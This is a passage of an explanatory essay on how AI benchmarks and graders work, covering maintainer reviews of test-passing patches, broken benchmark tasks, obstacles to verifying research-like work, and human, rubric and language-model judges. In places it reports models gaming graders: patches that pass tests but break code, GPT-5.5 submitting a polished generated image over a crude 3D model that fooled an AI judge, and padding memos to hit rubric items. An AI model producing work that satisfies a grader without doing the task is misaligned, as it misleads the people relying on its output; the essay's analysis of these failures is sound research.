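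Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had accepted years before. They approved only 68%. METR treated that rate as a perfect score, so a model with an approval rate of 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' approval rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 35 points before it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

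Some rejected patches only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported bug. A training program that grades with the same tests can't discourage these faults, because every patch that passes earns a reward of 1.

METR does not take the result as a limit on what the models could do, because each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. METR thinks better prompting might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may write code that maintainers like better. Approval also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this is weak evidence because the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, among models that were the best available when they came out.

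METR and OpenAI disagree about how often the tests are too strict. METR's maintainers also reviewed patches that had failed the tests on 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one of those tasks. OpenAI found unfair tests in more than half of the 138 tasks it reviewed. But the samples were very different. OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests should be concentrated, while METR included weaker models that presumably failed many sound tasks. Maintainers may also reject a patch that works correctly because it isn't good enough to merge.

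Both kinds of error turned up in SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. The leading models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported that a review led by AI agents had judged 27.4% of the tasks to be broken, and a review by engineers had judged 34.1% to be broken. Many of the tests were too strict, but for 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' main complaint was that an incomplete fix could pass. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after these reviews. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task.

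### Burnham's defence and Adamczewski's reply

Greg Burnham thinks benchmark scores remain informative, even though people read too much into them. On Epoch AI's podcast, Burnham argues that a high score shows a model can do tasks like those in the benchmark, unless the developer trained it on the test itself. Training on similar tasks doesn't undermine this claim, since it is one way to acquire the ability. But the score can't show how much the ability will help a working scientist or change the economy. Burnham therefore wants testers to choose tasks that matter in themselves. *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, for example, contains unsolved problems that some mathematician wants solved, so a model's solution would be valuable even if the skill didn't extend to anything else.

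This is a good answer to the worry about look-alike tasks. But a pass shows only that the model can satisfy the grader on such tasks, and METR's maintainers found that this may fall well short of doing the job.

Burnham's example of a benchmark that lasted is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023. Experts wrote the questions and tried each other's to make sure that, say, a physicist would find the chemistry hard. Reasoning models such as o1 did much better on it than earlier models, but Burnham judges that they didn't really exhaust it until the winter of 2025, two years after it appeared. By May 2026 Epoch AI was calling it clearly saturated. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, a report on independent tests, gives that model 93.18% on the hardest part of GPQA when an older model answers the questions Fable 5 refuses, and 55.56% when refusals count as failures.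 Both scores are correct, but someone who wants to use the model for science would need to know which one applies.

Tom Adamczewski, who led the work on MirrorCode, is less comfortable with GPQA's record. If told in 2020 that AI would answer such questions, Adamczewski would have predicted far larger effects on the economy and society than had occurred by the time models reached 50%. Adamczewski sees a pattern in this, though a naive forecast could also explain it. People design a benchmark to represent a broad ability, and models do well on it, but their usefulness lags behind. Another example is GDPval, a benchmark of tasks from many kinds of office work, which OpenAI presented as something like an early indicator of automation. Productivity statistics haven't moved to match.

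Burnham replies that GDPval's tasks were never a fair sample of a job. The model receives all the documents it needs and returns a single file, which is rare in real work. A high score should mean that people can hand such tasks to a model, and Burnham finds that they can. Burnham also thinks the benchmarks were right in a broader sense, since companies have invested enormous sums in AI and customers now pay for it. Adamczewski agrees that benchmarks are still worth building, but suspects that long, messy work may be inherently hard to turn into a test.

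MirrorCode gives some support to both of them. Its tasks are much larger than bug fixes and clearly useful. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI guesses that an unaided engineer would need 2 to 17 weeks. The model passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, which strictly counts as a failure, though few people would call it one. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* puts Opus 4.7's overall score at 56%, with the most complex programs still unsolved. The best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026).

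But MirrorCode's tasks are also exceptionally well specified, because the model can check any doubt against a working copy of the program. Few engineers get instructions that complete. In a comment on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a METR researcher says the tasks turned out less representative than METR had hoped, and that models had partly saturated them before the benchmark was finished.

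Memorisation may also have helped the models, since the original programs are open source. The evidence is mixed but fairly reassuring, because models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some they had memorised. Training on similar tasks could become a bigger problem. Epoch AI has published 22 of the 25 tasks, and developers could make more like them from almost any command-line program. Keeping the other three programs secret protects against leaks but doesn't stop models from training on similar tasks.

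More recent tests on real work favour Adamczewski. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index of AI capabilities. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) reports that the best model solved an average of 38.8% of ten tasks from companies' private code. That is less than half the top score on SWE-Bench Pro, but ten tasks are very few and they may be harder than that benchmark's.

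Part of the disagreement is about what counts as "tasks like those tested", and Adamczewski points out that nobody can say exactly. Burnham suggests investigating this by keeping two unrelated benchmarks secret, perhaps one of dull office work and one of video games, and seeing whether models improve on both at the same time. Improvement on both would suggest a general ability, unless a developer had happened to train on something close to both.

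## What makes a capability hard to test and hard to train

Many AI researchers share Adamczewski's suspicion about long, messy work, and often call it "unverifiable" or "hard to verify". These labels cover tasks that have little in common. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares sorting tasks into easy and hard to verify with sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. Grading a diet, for example, would require years of medical data, whereas grading a short story would require a view of what makes fiction good.

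At least six obstacles can prevent a developer from building a good grader, or from using it often enough to train a model:

- People don't agree on what counts as success.
- The outcome arrives too late.
- The model can't repeat the attempt from the same starting point.
- Each check costs too much.
- Success depends on how other people respond.
- Nobody can state the goal in advance.

### How the obstacles work

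*Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing benchmark tasks, gives a rough test of whether a task has an agreed standard. Two experts read the task, and each writes a program to check the answers. If every answer that passes one program also passes the other, the task is well specified. "Make this game more fun" fails this test because two game designers would look for different things.

A better grader doesn't remove this disagreement. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) includes a short proof of this for tasks where the right answer depends on something about the judge that the grader can't see. Suppose one editor would accept a story and another would reject it. A grader that sees only the story has to give a single verdict, so it is wrong about one of the editors. A developer can pick one editor in advance, but then the model learns to please that editor.

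Late outcomes slow training because each step starts from the model that the previous step produced. DeepSeek's 2025 run took 10,400 steps. If each step had to wait a day for results, the run would last more than 28 years. Fewer, larger steps would shorten the wait, but not enough to train a model to recommend diets whose effects take years to appear.

Other tasks have quick, clear outcomes but are hard to repeat. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Grant Sanderson* (2026), host Dwarkesh Patel says these tasks lack "grindability". Anyone can see whether an online order went through, but a shop's bot detectors would stop a developer from running a thousand attempts at the same checkout. Developers can build copies of websites instead, but this takes a lot of work. The attempts also need the same starting point, so that any difference in the results comes from what the model did. Eight attempts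 at a coding task can begin from identical copies of a repository, but if a model trades shares on eight different days, the market may explain the difference.

Fact-checking a long essay is hard mainly because it takes so much time, which can be more than writing the essay took, as Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Mathematicians face a similar problem with papers written by AI. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, passes on a complaint from the mathematician Alex Kontorovich. Even if 99 papers in 100 are right, a mathematician can't tell whether a given one is worth reading, because finding an error takes so much work. But checking can come to need fewer resources, and a commenter on *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* expects AI to automate tasks that merely take a lot of resources to check much sooner than the other kinds.

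A capability that depends on other people's reactions can be hard to test and train even when everyone agrees on what counts as success. A company can easily count a salesperson's sales, but a model learning to sell would have to practise on simulated customers, who may react differently from real ones.

Finally, the purpose of some work becomes clear only after someone has done it. A developer who wants a faster sorting program can describe success before anyone writes it, but a physicist looking for a useful new concept can't say exactly what it should do without already having much of the concept.

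### Difficulty, length and subjectivity

A task can be very hard without having any of these obstacles. One of Wei's examples is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 smaller hexagons of equal size. Good arrangements are hard to find, but a program can quickly check any arrangement and rank it by size. *Good Benchmarks* says that a small program can be as hard to write as a large one if the requirements are strict enough. If a task is so hard that every attempt fails, a model can't learn from it through GRPO, but the grader still works, and a stronger model may start to pass.

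Length alone isn't an obstacle either. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) forecast that by the end of the year, models would complete half of the software tasks that take people years or even decades, as long as the tasks are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. But longer work often has some of the six obstacles. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that people struggle to judge how well a human worker has done a job lasting weeks or months.

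Subjective work is sometimes easy to test. If the goal is to write a headline that a particular editor likes, that editor can judge it in seconds. Finding out whether a diet prevents heart attacks takes far longer, even though the answer is a matter of fact.

The table applies the six obstacles to some hard cases.

| Task | No agreed standard | Late outcome | Hard to repeat | Costly to check | Depends on other people | Goal unclear in advance |
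|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolved equation with a checking program | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Long essay to be fact-checked | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| New diet | partly | yes | partly | yes | partly | no |
| Short story | yes | no | no | partly | yes | partly |
| New mathematical definition | partly | yes | partly | yes | yes | yes |
| Research idea | partly | often | partly | often | partly | sometimes |

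Some of these entries are debatable. Wei's example diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", takes a moment to propose and years to check. Doctors could count heart attacks, but they would first have to agree to use that measure rather than weight or lifespan, and the volunteers would have to stick to the diet.

Short stories are hard to grade because readers disagree about them, even though a model can write as many versions as a developer likes and a reader can finish each one in minutes. Sanderson thinks models can tell a good student essay from a mediocre one, but not from something people would choose to read.

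Research ideas vary the most in how long they take to test. A proposal to change one setting in a training program may have a result by the evening, so a developer could test and train a model on proposals of that kind. A proposal for a new way of thinking about a subject takes longer to judge, as a new mathematical definition does.

### From Lagrange to group theory

Sanderson's main example of a verdict that takes a long time to reach is group theory, the study of symmetry. It grew out of the search for a formula to solve equations of degree five. Mathematicians already had formulas for degrees two, three and four.

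In the 18th century, Joseph-Louis Lagrange noticed that the known formulas for solving equations were connected with symmetry. For example, the 24 ways to rearrange the four variables in ab + cd produce only three different values, ab + cd, ac + bd and ad + bc. Expressions like this reduce an equation of degree four to one of degree three. To extend the method to degree five, Lagrange needed a suitable expression in five variables that took at most four values under all 120 rearrangements. There didn't seem to be one, so he didn't solve the problem, but he was right to study symmetry.

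About fifty years later, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula for degree five exists. Évariste Galois, then a teenager, studied the symmetries behind the formulas. His theory shows, in principle, which equations have solutions that can be written using roots. Reviewers rejected his papers, and he died in a duel. Joseph Liouville edited his notes more than a decade later, and roughly twenty years after that, Camille Jordan produced something like modern group theory. In the 20th century, Murray Gell-Mann used groups to predict the existence of quarks.

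A grader that rewarded solved problems would have credited Abel, who had already answered the main question. Human experts also missed the value of Galois's work. But Sanderson describes the papers as incoherent and without a complete proof, so the reviewers may have judged them correctly while missing the value of the idea. Recognition doesn't usually take this long, either. Sanderson notes that people saw right away that general relativity was a good theory.

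Sanderson would be surprised if a pass/fail benchmark ever measured the ability to come up with good conjectures. OpenAI could announce that its model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous claim about distances between points, because the result was unmistakable, but an announcement that a model had proposed a very good conjecture would convince few people. Sanderson expects to notice progress in the way mathematicians talk, for example if they start saying that a model helped them decide what to study.

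In the same conversation, Patel similarly distinguishes proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with prime numbers, from seeing that the question was worth asking, as Bernhard Riemann first had to do. Patel suggests that finding such questions could be the next test for AI.

### Finding one good concept among many weak ones

In an earlier interview, *Terence Tao* (2026), Patel asked Tao, a mathematician, how anyone would find a great idea among millions of AI-written papers. Patel's example was the bit, the unit of information. It appeared in the 1940s among many papers on communications engineering, but turned out to matter in other fields too.

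Tao thinks AI has made ideas almost effortless to produce, so the hard part is now finding out which ones move a subject forward. His answer to how we can tell was mostly the test of time. Scientists can debate a single paper and reach a consensus in a few years, but they can't do this for a thousand papers a day.

Tao also doubts that anyone can grade a scientific achievement in isolation, because its value depends partly on what people later do with it. Counting in tens, for example, is useful largely because everyone else does it. New ideas must also persuade people. Darwin wrote in plain English, while Newton wrote in Latin and invented new mathematics. Newton's work spread widely only after others explained it more simply. Tao doesn't see how to score persuasion precisely enough for reinforcement learning.

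A better theory can even look worse at first. A grader that measured accuracy would have scored Ptolemy's model of the planets above Copernicus's. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre, with the planets moving around it in circles. His model was simpler than Ptolemy's but less accurate, because astronomers had been adjusting Ptolemy's for more than a thousand years.

Sanderson suggests that a reward might also measure how concise an idea is, perhaps using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. That might have helped Copernicus, but Tao's account of Johann Bode shows a danger. Bode had a simple rule for the planets' distances from the Sun, which predicted a missing planet between Mars and Jupiter. Astronomers later found Uranus and then Ceres, and both fitted the rule, but Neptune's distance was far from what it predicted. Until Neptune was discovered,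 a grader that rewarded simplicity and accuracy would have favored a rule that fitted only by coincidence.

### Stepping stones that nobody was looking for

The AI researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman made a broader case against fixed objectives in their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. They argued that ambitious goals usually depend on earlier discoveries, or stepping stones, that look nothing like the goal, so people who keep only what brings them visibly closer will throw many stepping stones away.

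The position paper *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, including Lehman, 2026) applies a similar argument to AI research. It borrows the term exaptation from biology, where it describes a trait that evolves for one purpose and later serves another, as when bones from the jaws of early mammals became part of the ear.

Many useful ideas in science turned out to have uses that nobody had thought of when the ideas first appeared, so nobody could have written a benchmark for those uses at the time. Engineers designed graphics processors to draw images, and AI researchers later used them to train neural networks. Riemann's geometry of 1854 had no physical application until general relativity, about sixty years later. The mathematics behind backpropagation, the standard way to work out how a neural network's weights should change, appeared in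 a 1970 master's thesis on numerical errors that doesn't mention neural networks.

Benchmarks can also draw attention away from ideas that need more time to develop. The LSTM, a neural network for sequences such as speech, appeared in 1997, but the field moved to a rival method that did better on the benchmarks at the time. The LSTM was later used in voice assistants.

These examples are weaker evidence than they look, because all the ideas survived. Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can point to the discoveries that benchmarks prevented. They compare the situation to conservation, where people protect many species without knowing which will prove essential. They also cite research showing that AI researchers have concentrated on a narrower range of themes, though they accept that computing costs and the structure of the industry contribute to the narrowing.

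The argument applies only partly to RLVR, which rewards even a strange detour if it ends in a correct answer. But if a failed attempt contains an idea that would solve some other problem, and other attempts in the group pass, training makes both the failed attempt and the idea less likely. Developers could also reward novelty, as Lehman and Stanley did in novelty search, but most novel ideas are useless, and someone would still have to pick out the good ones.

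### Whether checking is easier than producing

These obstacles would matter less if people and models could usually recognise good ideas that they couldn't have come up with themselves. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, argued in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is easier than generation in many domains.

Leike's formal argument comes from computer science. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class for which it can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes. Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems outside P, for which finding a solution is harder than checking one. Leike sees the same pattern in everyday life, where football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play well, and buyers can compare phones they couldn't build.

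For research, Leike cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. Leike estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and its four reviews take 12 hours in total, yet the committees agreed on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions. Two committees that each accepted papers at random, at NeurIPS's rate of roughly a quarter, would agree about 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²), so 77% is less impressive than it sounds. Both committees can also be wrong about a paper they agree on.

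In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disputes the claim that solutions are generally easy to check, which Wentworth attributes to Paul Christiano. Wentworth points out that, by definition, NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the formal argument doesn't apply to other problems. Wentworth thinks most practical problems aren't in NP. For example, someone buying a fridge can't write down a test for the best one, because people don't understand their own long-term values well enough.

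Wentworth also claims that most household objects have flaws that their owners never noticed but would have paid to avoid. For instance, a badly placed desk and screen can make someone hold their neck at an awkward angle, which leads to pain later, when the cause isn't obvious.

Some commenters replied that this shows only that checking can be hard, and that checking may still be easier than producing. Finding the faults in a chair takes less skill than making a better one. Wentworth answered that buyers can easily get the qualities they know how to check, but they don't know how to check every quality that matters. Another commenter listed zeppelins, supersonic airliners and pigeon-guided bombs as ideas that looked good until people had spent heavily developing them.

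Leike accepts that checking work isn't always easier than producing it. Signing your own name is easier than checking whether a signature is genuine, and deliberately hidden flaws may be much harder to find than honest mistakes. In another of Leike's examples, a reviewer who can't safely run a piece of code may find it easier to rewrite the code than to search it for a hidden flaw.

A similar problem arises with programs that must eventually stop. They are easy to write, but no general method can tell whether every possible program will stop. A grader can avoid this problem by rejecting any program that doesn't obviously stop, since the programmer can usually write a clearer one. The same policy would harm research, because it would reject valuable ideas that aren't obviously correct, like Galois's.

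Both sides compare the time needed to check work with the time needed to produce it, but a developer also needs checks that take little time in absolute terms. Twelve hours of review is short compared with the 1,000 hours it took to write a paper, but a developer can't spend that long on each of the millions of attempts in a training run.

Models could do the checking instead, and there is some evidence that they can recognise answers they can't yet produce. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, separate three forms of this gap:

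- A factual gap is the difference between recognising a fact and recalling it.
- A computational gap is the difference between checking a solution and finding one, as in P versus NP.
- An aesthetic gap is the difference between recognising great work and creating it.

Davidson and colleagues studied the factual gap by training eight fairly small models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models consistently learned to recognise a correct answer before they could give it. But when the team replaced some answers and continued training, the models gave the new answers while still accepting the old ones as correct. These results may not extend to research taste, which seems closer to the aesthetic gap. The team notes that aesthetic quality is hard to measure objectively, so it would be much harder to show that a model recognises it reliably.

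### How preparation and better models change the answer

Whether a task is verifiable also depends on what the grader is given. Kim points out in *Rethinking Verifiability* that without an answer key, checking the answer to a competition problem is almost as hard as solving the problem.

People can therefore make many tasks more verifiable by preparing for them. According to Patel, DeepSeek trained a model to check mathematical proofs written in ordinary language, and used a second checker to make sure the first one's feedback was good. Late outcomes become less of an obstacle as records build up, because old forecasts can be graded once their outcomes are known. Sometimes preparation helps only a little. Wei gives the example of asking for the name of a Dutch footballer. A list of famous players would help the grader, but a correct answer might not be on it. For a new mathematical definition,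 nobody knows what such a list should contain.

As models improve, checking their work can become easier or harder. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems from 12 benchmarks and judge one another's solutions without an answer key. Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at judging solutions, though extra ability made little difference on the easiest problems. But stronger models also made mistakes that were harder to detect, so a grader that works well today may miss a later model's errors. The study's strongest models are now old, so the size of the effect may have changed.

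A task can come to look more verifiable as models improve, as a small 2026 experiment illustrates. A researcher asked 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment from *AI Safety via Debate*, a 2018 paper by Irving, Christiano and Amodei. In the original experiment, a small neural network acts as the judge and tries to identify a handwritten digit from only six pixels. Two debaters take turns revealing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. They choose their moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible sequences of moves.

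The researcher wrote 14 requirements for a correct reproduction and gave each model three attempts. GPT-3 soon strayed from the task. GPT-3.5 set up the digit classifier but got other parts wrong, and GPT-4 Turbo used placeholders for the hardest parts. o1 was the first to build a real search and debate, in one of its attempts. GPT-4.1 and o3 came close but made subtle errors, such as leaving out a minus sign on the liar's turns, so the two debaters worked together. Most attempts by GPT-5 and its successors succeeded, including all three by GPT-5.6.

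Pass/fail results barely changed until GPT-5, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, about three years earlier. The researcher argues that in 2023 the task would have seemed unsuitable for RLVR because the attempts were too poor for a grader to tell good ones from bad. Once models produced partial solutions, a grader could rank them using the same 14 requirements.

This shows that people can mistake a difficult task for an unverifiable one, and that repeated failure can hide progress. Models' research ideas might be improving in the same way while experts still reject them all. But one task and 36 attempts can't show how common this is. A count of requirements can also mislead, because a missing minus sign breaks only a small part of the program but ruins the experiment.

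The experiment is especially weak evidence about new ideas because hardly any of the six obstacles applied to it. The goal was fixed, the model could start again, and nobody had to wait years to judge the answer. The researcher could list what a correct answer needed because Irving, Christiano and Amodei had already published one. For a new idea, someone would have to write the requirements before anyone had the idea, probably based on earlier successful ideas. For example, mathematicians who wanted a formula for solving degree-five equations might have required progress towards a formula, and Lagrange's study of symmetry would have scored badly by that standard.

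## Rubrics and human judges for work without a single right answer

Experts can judge plenty of useful work that has no answer key. A lawyer can tell whether a memo would satisfy a client, and an art director can tell whether a logo looks professional. Their judgements are enough to build a benchmark, but training needs a verdict on every attempt, and experts are too slow and expensive to provide one. Developers have tried having a language model apply the experts' judgement, or rewriting the work as questions with known answers.

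### Benchmarks that people grade

GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of office work, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own jobs. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average and usually ends in a file, such as a spreadsheet with a price quote for medical equipment. For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compare the model's file with a human expert's, without being told which is which, and pick the better one or call it a tie.

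At the benchmark's 2025 release, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of the comparisons. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026. Appearance explains some of these verdicts. Opus 4.1 stood out for formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. The experts may also have guessed where a file came from, since Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

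The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses 240 larger projects. Most are work that freelancers had already sold to clients, such as product animations and floor plans. The projects took an average of 29 hours. Three people compare the model's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the model's version. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) first tried a detailed list of criteria for each project, but found that work could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

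Mazeika and colleagues' judges agreed 94.4% of the time on whether to accept a piece of work. This is weak evidence that the judges were reliable, because the best model at the time completed only 2.5% of the projects, and two judges who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time. Better evidence is that many failures were obvious, such as an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. When judges had to say which of two AI deliverables was better, or call them equal, they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The researchers expect agreement on acceptance to fall as models' work becomes more complex.

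That may already be happening, because models have improved quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The newsletter Import AI (2026), which covered the update in July, gives the top score as 16.1%.

Human judges can grade work that has no answer key, but other obstacles to grading remain. The Remote Labor Index leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client and jobs whose results take time to appear, such as search-engine optimisation. GDPval's tasks also leave out communication between people.

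Grading by human judges also takes a lot of time. GDPval's main results rest on nine comparisons for each task and model, or 1,980 per model. Each comparison takes slightly more than an hour on average, so one person would need about a year of full-time work to grade one model. That is feasible for a test, but training can require far more grading. DeepSeek's 2025 training run produced 512 attempts in each of its 10,400 steps. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers, which is unusually many for a study of this kind but would have covered only about 117 of those steps.

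### Borrowing judges from contests and journals

Testers can save some of the effort by using judges who already do this work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI proofs by the same criteria as the students' proofs, and Google's model earned a gold medal. A problem can have many valid proofs, so an answer key isn't enough. The judges start with extensive marking guides and revise them when contestants do something the guides don't cover. The judges of each proof then argue over their assessments.

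Burnham wants testers to copy this arrangement elsewhere. In Epoch AI's article on what should replace classic benchmarks, Burnham asks whether an AI could win a best-paper award at a machine-learning conference, publish a law review article or win a short-story contest. On Epoch AI's podcast, Adamczewski suggests ordinary peer review as another test. Reviewers might spend 5% or 10% of their time on AI-written papers, and AI companies could perhaps pay them well for it. Burnham says the money could help fields that are short of reviewers, but worries about flooding editors with submissions.

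This approach provides an established standard, which is hard to build from scratch. But a journal's reviewers can disagree, as the NeurIPS experiment showed, and a contest gives few verdicts. Burnham accepts that scores will arrive slowly and suggests repeating a contest every four months or so, but about three verdicts a year are too few to train a model on.

Some tests can't be repeated. In Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), Burnham's favourite test of whether AI can do a whole job is Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and runs. Anyone can see how the business does, but nobody can restart the same week with the same customers to compare eight ways of running it.

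### A language model in the judge's chair

A language model can grade in minutes, day and night, so it removes the obstacle of cost. The question is whether its verdicts match those of the experts it replaces. OpenAI built an automated grader for GDPval from GPT-5. Patwardhan and colleagues score a loss as 0, a tie as 0.5 and a win as 1, and calculate agreement as:

agreement = 1 − |H − A|

H is the human's score and A is the automated grader's, so a tie against a win counts as half agreement. By this measure, the grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Neither figure is high, given that two graders picking at random among win, tie and loss would score about 56%.

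Agreement was lower than average when the grader judged strong OpenAI models, which fits earlier findings that models tend to favour their own answers. This matters for training because developers usually want a grader at least as capable as the model being trained, and the obvious choice is often a closely related model.

A newer judge did about as well. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to grade GDPval tasks and compared 32 of its verdicts with those of human experts. The judge and the experts agreed on 23, or 72%, though with so few comparisons the true rate could easily be 15 points higher or lower. In a separate check, the Gemini judge and two judges from other companies agreed with one another 72% to 77% of the time.

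The Center for AI Safety had a worse experience. It built a judge that opens both deliverables in real applications and inspects them as a client might. It then adjusted the judge's threshold until the judge accepted about 3% of the work from four earlier models, roughly the human rate. On newer models the judge was far too generous:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
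|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

For one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and supply realistic pictures of it. It submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture supposedly showed was crude and had no textures. A judge can catch this only by examining the 3D file, and current AI models are poor at operating 3D software. The Center concludes that an AI judge has the same limitations as the AI workers it grades.

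GPT-5.5's work fooled this judge even though the model wasn't being trained against it. The Center's setup may have contributed, because a second AI reviews each deliverable and sends it back until the reviewer approves it or the budget runs out. This could favour work that looks good to an AI. The Center found that this loop improved results, and doesn't connect the loop with the judge's mistakes.

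Despite the inflated scores, the judge ranked the models almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. That would be encouraging for GRPO training if it also held for attempts at a single project. GRPO uses only relative scores, so overrating every attempt equally does no harm. But if one of eight attempts contains a faked picture and the judge scores it highest, that attempt gets the largest advantage and the model learns to fake pictures.

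Burnham doubts that vague, qualitative judgements by language models will make good benchmarks, and sees more promise in strict programs and human judges. Adamczewski is more interested in how to make AI judging work. Both could be right, because a judge's task can be made much less vague.

### Questions a language model can check

APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor, does this by breaking each judgement into small questions. Its 480 tasks come from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and take experts about two hours each. The model works without web access in a set of files with a lot of irrelevant material, and about 90% of the tasks end in a written answer. For each task, the professionals also wrote a rubric listing facts a good answer should contain.

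In one task, a company has suffered a data breach, and the model must decide in a memo whether the company violated the European privacy law GDPR. Burnham says a memo might lose a point if it doesn't state whether the company violated a particular clause. A language model checks whether the memo contains the statement each rubric item requires, so it doesn't have to judge whether the memo is good.

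The best score in February 2026 was 30%, by Opus 4.6. Brand and Burnham consider the grading reasonable because the rubric items are fairly objective, though they don't report how often the grading matches a lawyer's verdict. Mazeika and colleagues found rubrics inadequate for freelance projects. The two views are compatible because much of a legal analysis can be split into statements that are present or absent, whereas a logo can satisfy every item on a rubric and still look amateurish.

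A model could exploit a rubric like this by discussing every clause it can find, since a long memo is more likely to contain the required statements. Items that deduct points for false or irrelevant claims would help, but someone has to think of them in advance.

### From criteria to a reward

Once a language model can score an answer against a rubric, a developer can use the score as a reward. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for medicine and science in *Rubrics as Rewards*. They had OpenAI models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 questions, using existing reference answers as a guide. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, then wrote 16 answers to each question, GPT-4o-mini scored them, and the researchers used the scores to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO.

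In the simplest version, the judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is:

r = (w_1c_1 + … + w_kc_k) / (w_1 + … + w_k)

Here k is the number of criteria, w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. With a single criterion, such as a match with an answer key, this is ordinary RLVR.

One of the questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. Suppose answer A shows the calculation and recommends 150 mEq without explaining why, while answer B does the same calculation and recommends all 780.

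| Criterion | Label | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | Essential | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | Essential | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | Important | 0.7 | no | no |
| Shows the steps, then adjusts the dose | Important | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Uses the patient's data | Important | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| Interprets the patient's acid level | Optional | 0.3 | no | no |
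| Warns about correcting too quickly | Pitfall | 0.9 | no | no |

The weights add up to 5.3. Answer A earns 3.4, so its reward is 3.4 / 5.3, or about 0.64. Answer B earns 1.7, for a reward of about 0.32. If the group's average reward is 0.5, GRPO makes answers like A more likely and answers like B less likely.

A rubric that gives partial credit can rank answers that would all fail a pass/fail test, but the top-ranked one may still be dangerous. If the other 15 answers only apply the formula, each gets 0.19, and answer B gets an advantage of +3.87 even though it recommends an unsafe dose.

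Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the judge read the whole rubric and give a single mark from 1 to 10. This did better overall than the weighted sum, which they call potentially brittle. Such a judge could give answer B a very low mark because of the dose, but the reasons for the mark are harder to inspect.

### How much the rubric contributes

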